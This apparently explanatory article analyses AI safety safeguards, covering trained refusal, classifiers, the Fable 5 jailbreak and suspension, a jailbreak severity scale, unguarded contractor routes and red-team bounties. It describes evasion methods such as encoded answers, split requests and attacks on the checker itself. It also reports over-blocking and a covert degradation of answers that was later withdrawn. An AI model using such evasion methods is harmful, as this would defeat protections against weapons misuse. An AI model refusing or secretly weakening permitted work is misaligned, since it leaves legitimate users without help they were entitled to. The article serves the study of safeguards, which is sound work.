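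Training also covers subjects that nobody has built a checker for. In 2026, a hacker claimed to have obtained sensitive information from Fable 5 on subjects including explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons. For many less dangerous subjects, a company probably relies mainly on what the model learned in training.

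Neither safeguard is reliable once people can download a model and run it themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, explains that users can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any monitoring models. The developer can't patch weaknesses in downloaded copies. Trained refusal still has some value because it comes with the model and works for anyone who doesn't try to remove it. The institute has seen early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but it's unclear how precise this can be.

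Trained refusal alone is easiest to justify for everyday requests with limited potential for harm. It covers every subject, needs no separate system and lets the model give a useful partial answer. A checker is most useful where the harm is severe and the forbidden content is narrow enough to describe, especially if the developer expects to change the rules often.

Using rule checking and trained refusal together also lets each be less strict. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude that it isn't the only safeguard, so it can give people the benefit of the doubt more often. This reasoning holds only where another safeguard covers the subject, and it doesn't apply to the constitution's firm prohibitions.

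### The arithmetic of two layers

The share of attacks that gets past both layers depends on how well the checker handles the attacks that refusal has already failed to stop:

```
share that beats both = share that beats refusal
                        × share of those that also beats the checker
```

In Anthropic's test of machine-written jailbreaks, 86% got past the model's trained refusal and 4.4% got past both refusal and the classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal.

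This figure already takes account of any weaknesses that the two layers share, because it counts only attacks that beat refusal. Separate success rates don't. Suppose two layers each stop 90% of all attacks:

| Share of attacks beating the first layer that also beat the second | Share beating both | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% | 18% |
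| 50% | 5% | 64% |
| 100% (identical failures) | 10% | 88% |

Testing each layer alone would give the same 90% in every row, so to find out which row applies, a developer has to test the checker on the attacks that refusal missed. The last column treats attempts as independent, so it gives only a rough idea of how quickly the difference grows.

When the two layers make the same mistakes, more attacks get through, but fewer harmless requests are wrongly stopped. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests, together they stop almost 2% when their mistakes are independent, but only 1% when they stop the same requests. Ideally, the layers would miss different attacks and make the same few mistakes on harmless requests. Developers can't easily arrange this, because training the layers differently tends to make both kinds of mistake differ.

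Safeguards that sometimes fail can still make a long project difficult. Anthropic illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on its most successful red-teamer. The chance of succeeding at all ten steps of a ten-step project is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because a method that works on one question will probably work on most of the others.

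### Tests that separate the layers

Anthropic measured the contribution of each layer by taking a random tenth of the prompts from its first red-teaming programme and running them against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusal | About 14% |
| Trained refusal and a request classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, a request classifier and an answer classifier | 0.5% |

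Trained refusal stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on an unguarded model. The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest, close to the 95% in the machine-written test. Most prompts failed even without safeguards, probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid being blocked, so the answers didn't address the original questions.

The test probably makes trained refusal look weaker than it was. The red-teamers were attacking a system that already included it, so they had reason to avoid prompts that Claude would obviously refuse. The classifiers also had an unfair advantage because they were early prototypes, too strict for ordinary use. Still, Anthropic concluded that the classifiers largely determine how hard the whole system is to break, so when it later compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models, it didn't expect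 the change of model to affect the result much.

Trained refusal has improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks. As refusal improves, the attacks that still get through are increasingly the difficult ones. Some of them may be difficult for a checker too, so we can't assume that it would stop 95% of the remaining 8.5%.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports on the layers separately. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no known jailbreak of critical severity. Readers can't combine these results into a success rate for attacks on both layers.

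The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a complete system. It tested protections against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one. The experts used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

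The institute attributes recent progress to several changes, including deliberative alignment, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so checkers alone can't explain the increase. More capable models probably don't explain it either, since general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks across the models in a public attack competition. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters more.

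Progress has also been uneven across subjects. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The institute could better judge how many expert hours each layer adds if it attacked the same model with and without its checkers.

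## How jailbreaks get past the check

To beat both layers, an attacker has to get a useful answer out of the guarded model and keep the checker from recognising it. These aims often conflict, because a model usually does worse work when it has to disguise what it writes. An attacker who finds a route where no checker is running avoids this conflict.

### Four weaknesses and how developers respond

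A classifier that reads only the guarded model's answer may judge it harmless if the model has disguised it in a way the attacker can decode. Anthropic found that its 2025 classifiers were vulnerable to this. Some disguises are readable without any context, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from examples. Others can be understood only by reading the request as well, which is why Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier.

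An attacker can also split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless and have the model put them together. The same problem arose innocently for the pharmacy's checker when a customer mentioned her daughter's age two messages before asking about a dose. Reading the answer helps here too, because Anthropic found that the model often reassembles the pieces as it replies and that the result tends to resemble the ciphers its classifiers already learn to block.

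When someone splits a request across separate conversations or accounts, only a check across conversations can connect the pieces. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had given less priority to such offline monitoring for chemical and biological weapons because the results weren't actionable enough, but by the summer it was using self-assessment to look for accounts with repeated flags. In the February report, Anthropic also considered whether someone could get help with a weapon by asking only questions that look innocent individually. It thinks this is unlikely to work because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics, but it published no measurements.

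Other attacks exploit the boundary of a rule, where forbidden requests look much like permitted ones and a small change of wording may move a request across. Developers respond by adding a safety margin, setting the threshold so that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only the content in the margin, which the developer isn't very worried about. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would block more legitimate work.

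Finally, an attacker can aim at the checker itself. Most checkers are language models, so a message can contain text meant to change the checker's verdict instead of the guarded model's answer. Developers can train the checker on such attempts, or combine two checkers that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Anthropic's January 2026 system does this with its weighted sum of the probe's and classifier's scores. Suppose an attack lowers the classifier's score from 4 to −4 but leaves the probe's score at 4:

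```
0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × −4 = 0.4
```

The total is still positive, so the system rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not. But if an attack lowers the probe's score far enough, the exchange never reaches the classifier, so attackers gain more by targeting the probe.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Anthropic measured how much two evasion methods reduce the quality of a model's answers. Both methods split the request into pieces and disguise the answer. The researchers tested them with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and let the model reason before choosing an answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy, assuming four options per question, so that guessing would score 25%.

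| | Accuracy | Share of the lead over guessing that remains | Chance of five correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 74.2% | 100% | 22% |
| First method | 32.3% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Second method | 49% | 49% | 2.8% |

With the first method, the model did little better than guessing. With the second, it kept about half of its advantage, which could still be useful to someone who can check the answers. The figures in the last column are only a rough guide to how errors build up over a long project, because they are calculated as if the questions were independent.

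Anthropic's February 2026 risk report treats long projects as the main danger. It assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a jailbreak that works only briefly or gives unreliable answers would be of limited use. Anthropic says it isn't sure of this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

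The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the single session deserves more attention. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems that a single good answer could solve. If so, the average loss of accuracy matters less than whether the attacker can get that one correct answer, perhaps by asking several times.

The two measurements also don't show the smallest loss of ability that evasion can cause. Neither method used a disguise that depends on the request, which was the main weakness an exchange classifier was needed to address. Anthropic considers the gap between the two results worrying because it suggests that attackers can find new methods that preserve more of the model's ability. More capable models may also lose less ability when they have to follow complicated instructions about how to write.

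### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic added separate cybersecurity classifiers. In the month before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. Readers of his blog attributed the jailbreak to Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for breaking the safeguards of almost every major model. One reader doubted that the jailbreak meant much, because very few users have the experience to do the same. Anthropic disputed that one claimed jailbreak counted as a jailbreak of its safety systems.

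Researchers at Amazon reported a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order required Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals wherever they lived, including its own employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

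*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban by 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment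 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic's main defence is that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, the less capable models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before. Anthropic describes what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 as routine cyberdefence work, which the model's classifiers would normally have blocked only as a precaution.

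Critics put more weight on how soon the safeguards failed. Schneier complains that Anthropic presented Fable 5 as the safe version of a dangerous model, but its guardrails lasted only days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If weaker models could do the same work, the jailbreak probably did little harm, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the Amazon report, not what a more skilled person could have found in other software with the same technique. The 99% figure is limited in a similar way, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop that technique and hasn't said how well it stops variations. The favourable verdict on the safeguards as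 a whole is better evidence, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was hard to settle partly because governments and AI companies had no common way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic broadly distinguishes three levels. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

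After the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a more exact system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
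| **Breadth** | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The capability score depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If the model produces many possible exploits and only an expert can tell which ones work, the score is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

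Assessors add the four scores and convert the total to a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A zero for capability gain ends the process at level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

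Anthropic illustrates the capability score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon technique would probably also be rated level 0 under the draft scale if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The finding that led to 19 days of suspension might therefore have been classed as merely informational. The rating depends heavily on the choice of comparison, and the developer, who will often make that choice, has an obvious interest in finding that other models can do the same.

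Measuring only the gain over existing tools has a more basic problem. If several companies' models share a dangerous weakness, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers benefit from all of them. Anthropic's risk reports try to address this by assessing both the risk its models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. The draft scale has no equivalent of the second assessment, but it does seem useful for deciding which weakness to fix first, one of its stated purposes. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will immediately begin deploying preliminary protections.

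### Traffic that no checker reads

A checker with no known jailbreak still offers no protection if it doesn't see the traffic or if the software around it doesn't act on its verdict. In tests of Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, a deployment error let users see up to 128 tokens after a classifier raised a flag.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a much larger failure. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, which gave them far more freedom than rating a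 fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system neither stopped dangerous exchanges nor recorded them. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could stop the sort of person the classifiers were meant to guard against. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these companies.

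To look for misuse afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Reviewers found no serious misuse in those 62. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model scanning transcripts can miss disguised content for the same reasons a classifier can.

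The gap also undermined an earlier safety judgement. In February 2026, when the contractor traffic had been unguarded for about nine months, Anthropic rated the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as very low. It has since raised the rating from very low to low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic did test for inconsistent coverage. According to the February report, it regularly sent the same prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. The report's description of this test doesn't mention the feedback platforms. Such a test can find faults only on the routes it covers, so a developer first needs a complete list of the ways people can reach the model.

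According to the same report, having the classifiers down while the model answers harmful questions is somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse, because a jailbreak usually takes skill and reduces the quality of the answers. Anthropic had expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. For people with access to the feedback platforms, the classifiers were missing every day for eleven months.

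Other gaps are deliberate, because some legitimate users need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic exempts these users after a manual review. As of February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic also offers models without these classifiers on secret and top-secret US government networks, where users need security clearances. An attacker might get around the classifiers by passing the review or stealing an exempt user's access key. Anthropic watches for leaked keys, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individuals instead of the whole organisation.

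In another incident, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key for Claude Mythos Preview and could talk to it without restrictions. Thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He is more troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had reached the model by a route without classifiers. Prompt-based jailbreaks still matter, since most people can't use an unguarded route. But a jailbreak success rate measured on the main product doesn't cover these other routes.

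### What red-teaming can establish

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A series of failed attacks proves much less. In Anthropic's tests of its January 2026 system, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. A common statistical rule puts the upper end of a 95% interval at 3 divided by the number of attempts when there are no successes:

```
3 ÷ 198,000 = about 1 in 66,000
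```

An attacker who made a million similar attempts could therefore still succeed about 15 times. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will choose their attempts much as the red-teamers did. This is the weaker part of the argument, as outside experts showed when they succeeded against the two-stage cascade.

The February 2026 risk report describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic offered attackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and paid smaller amounts for partial ones to encourage people to keep trying. On average, more than 100 people a month tested the classifiers on eight biological questions. Anthropic also paid outside firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks on sale. The firms found no universal ones, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have reached the places where people trade jailbreaks.

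Anthropic's *Previous goals* (October 2026) compares an automated system with human participants in bounties on three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers. The bounties ran from 20 April to 11 September. Each generation had the same eight questions, which made 24 comparisons. The automated system did better than the best human submission in 23 of them and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

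This is strong evidence that the bounties had not found the best possible attacks. A classifier that held up well against people for months could fail against a better attack in two days. The low success rates in earlier bounties therefore partly reflected the participants' skill and patience.

The result doesn't show that outsiders could do equally well. Anthropic gave no figures for the computing power its system used and didn't say what access the system had to the classifiers' scores. An outside attacker would have less information and might lose their account after repeated flags. The comparison also treated each question separately, so the system could have won its 23 comparisons by using a different method for each question, without finding a universal jailbreak.

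Automated red-teaming may be most useful for testing repairs. A developer can run it on every new version of a classifier and learn within days whether a change has helped, instead of waiting months for a bounty. Anthropic needs to speed up its repairs, and admitted in February 2026 that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately had taken longer than it hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent, and because many of them exploited overlapping weaknesses, some of the fixes may also have stopped undiscovered attacks.

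Even frequent testing measures a classifier only against the attackers available now. Thezvi observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources were, and doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. Anthropic (2026) promises in its safety roadmap to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

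## Harmless answers that are blocked

A developer can make a checker harder to evade by making it stricter, but the extra blocks then mostly affect harmless users. Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate checker mostly flags harmless ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. A checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. A tenfold change in the harm rate or the false-positive rate alters this a great deal:

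| Harmful exchanges per million | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Making harm ten times as common has the same effect as making false alarms a tenth as common, because the balance depends on the ratio between the two rates:

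```
correct flags ÷ false flags ≈ harm rate × catch rate ÷ false-positive rate
```

The catch rate matters much less here. If the checker caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

A thousand wrong flags may still be a fair price for stopping 95 serious harms, but the price falls on particular people.

### Who gets the false positives

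Suppose biologists write 2,000 of the million exchanges. A checker that wrongly flags 30% of theirs and 0.04% of everyone else's makes about 1,000 mistakes, which is still 0.1% of all exchanges. The biologists get 60% of the wrong flags, although they write only 0.2% of the exchanges. If the mistakes were independent, a biologist who asked ten questions a day would have a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong flag on any given day.

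A refusal rate on general traffic, such as the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its January 2026 system, therefore mostly reflects people who never ask about pathogens or exploits. The rate can fall as the problem gets worse, because professionals who keep getting blocked may take their questions elsewhere. To measure how often the system blocks harmless answers to specialists, a developer needs a separate rate for each field, based on questions that specialists actually ask.

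*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Blocks must have affected more than a third of the questions. The effect on the model's overall score was much smaller.

On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

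### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". It reported that less than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, which at that time was to Opus 4.8. This figure isn't comparable with a refusal rate per exchange, because a session can contain many exchanges and is counted if even one is blocked.

Much of the strictness came from the deliberately wide safety margin. Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

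A simple rule shows why a developer might want a very wide margin. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when:

```
p × harm of a miss  >  (1 − p) × harm of a false positive
```

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it does a million times as much, the limit is about one in a million, and very few questions about viruses would pass. This rule assumes that blocking prevents the harm. If an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, a miss does less additional harm, so the developer should block less.

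Anthropic argues that in biology an attacker couldn't easily do so. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that Anthropic says "they could not find anywhere else". In one evaluation, Anthropic asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable's class beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

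Anthropic also compares the broad block with a delayed release rather than an unrestricted one. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have kept Fable 5 from all users, including the many who never ask about biology, for weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary block, but it gets weaker the longer the block lasts.

Users soon found that the margin was wide enough to block harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, but not the day after that. According to the French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, security researchers complained that simple code analysis set off filters that seemed to react to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers don't use a list of keywords,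 but a classifier can learn to rely too heavily on alarming words. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some sessions stopped mid-task.

The classifier that Anthropic added before the model's return in July 2026 increased wrong flags on routine coding and debugging, even though Anthropic lists debugging among the uses its cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to block.

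### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity fallbacks came with a notice, but another safeguard was applied without one. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card about requests for cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

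The people most likely to be among the 300 criticized the policy despite the small percentage. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. Understanding AI reports that critics also feared academics could no longer test the model reliably. A safety researcher who unknowingly received weakened answers might publish wrong conclusions about what the model can do.

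Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them.

The day after launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation for having hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

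The change may therefore have increased the number of wrong blocks, but it was probably an improvement for users. People who might have trusted a weakened answer could now see a fallback notice and rephrase the question, use another model or complain. Users also could not check Anthropic's claim about false positives while the safeguard was hidden. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

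### What Anthropic loosened and what stayed blocked

The August 2026 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly helped with everyday questions. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to answer far more requests to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology, and to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models.

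The 85% figure is probably a poor measure of the change for those researchers. In August, Anthropic described it as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version of the model, describes it as a fall in wrong flags on elementary biology and medical questions. A virologist could have seen no improvement.

Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code also fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1. Part of this drop came from Anthropic changing the rules to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still diverted requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws.

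In November, Fable 5.2 reduced blocks again. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Combining these percentages gives a rough idea of the total change:

| | Cybersecurity blocks | Biology blocks |
|---|---|---|
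| Fable 5 before each change | 100 | 100 |
| After the August biology update and Fable 5.1 | 40 | 15 |
| Fable 5.2 | 16 | 9 |

The totals are only approximate because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different units. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. That claim is harder for outsiders to verify than the fall in blocks, because users notice when a block disappears but usually can't tell when the safeguards miss something harmful.

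### Making wrong blocks rarer or less costly

Fallback limits what a user loses from a false positive to the difference between two models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and they scored 55.8% and 60.9% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newer pair scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a science benchmark. These gaps are modest, but they are averages, and a user whose work depends on the stronger model loses more.

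Fallback makes each false positive less harmful, which also makes a wider safety margin easier to justify under the rule above. A developer might then block more harmless requests than it would if every block were an outright refusal.

Staged checking reduces wrong blocks. Suppose a second checker reviews the 95 correct flags and 1,000 false ones from the first example. If it confirms 95% of the harmful exchanges and clears 90% of the harmless ones, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones remain. The share of correct flags rises from 9% to 47%, but the system misses about five more harmful exchanges. Specialists may benefit much less, because a question that resembles an attacker's can confuse both checkers.

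An appeal usually comes too late for someone in the middle of a task. It is more useful for correcting the classifier, since each successful appeal gives the developer a labelled example of a mistake. Anthropic also uses the traffic it retains for safety monitoring to find and reduce false positives. Appeals can't reveal every mistake because many users will give up instead of appealing. Attackers can also appeal.

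Narrower rules have worked best so far, as the biology update and the decision to allow vulnerability searches show. They help when harmless requests differ in content from harmful ones, but not when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question, which is probably the case for much of what Fable still blocks.

### Proving who is asking

Verified access addresses this last problem by changing who the users are. If checking identities made harmful requests ten times rarer, only about 1% of the checker's flags in the first example would be correct. The developer would then have good reason to loosen the checker for verified users.

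Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Approved users may still have some permitted work blocked. A firm that uses the program to serve customers needs a separate approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

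Honest applicants can also be rejected for reasons they can't easily change. An earlier version of the program's page says that Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could force it to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

For life scientists, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply to a similar program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program open only to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. These conditions favour large institutions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent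 two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which an independent researcher could hardly do.

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to handing over an ID, giving up data retention exemptions and waiting days for permission to protect the service, with no guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, confirmed the problem and helped fix it. The engineer argues that criminals will use such models anyway, so the checks mainly delay people who follow the rules.

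This objection is strong in the engineer's case. Another model could do the same work, so the block protected nobody, and even a two-day review would have left the flaw open for longer. Anthropic has published similar reasoning, and considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find. The objection is weaker for advanced biology, if Anthropic is right that Fable can give help an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

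## Misapplied rules and cases the rules did not foresee

A checker can give a wrong verdict because it misapplies the rules or because the rules don't cover the case. If it passes an answer that gives the dose on the package for a 10-year-old, it has misapplied the pharmacy's rules, which clearly forbid this. If a customer asks how much painkiller to give a dog, even a checker that applies the rules perfectly might pass the answer, because the author of the rules was thinking only of people. A better checker would fix the first mistake, but to fix the second, the pharmacy has to change the rules or decide what happens in cases they omit.

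### How often models misapply rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured misapplied rules using 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, on subjects such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 different rules. The checker must list every rule the chatbot broke.

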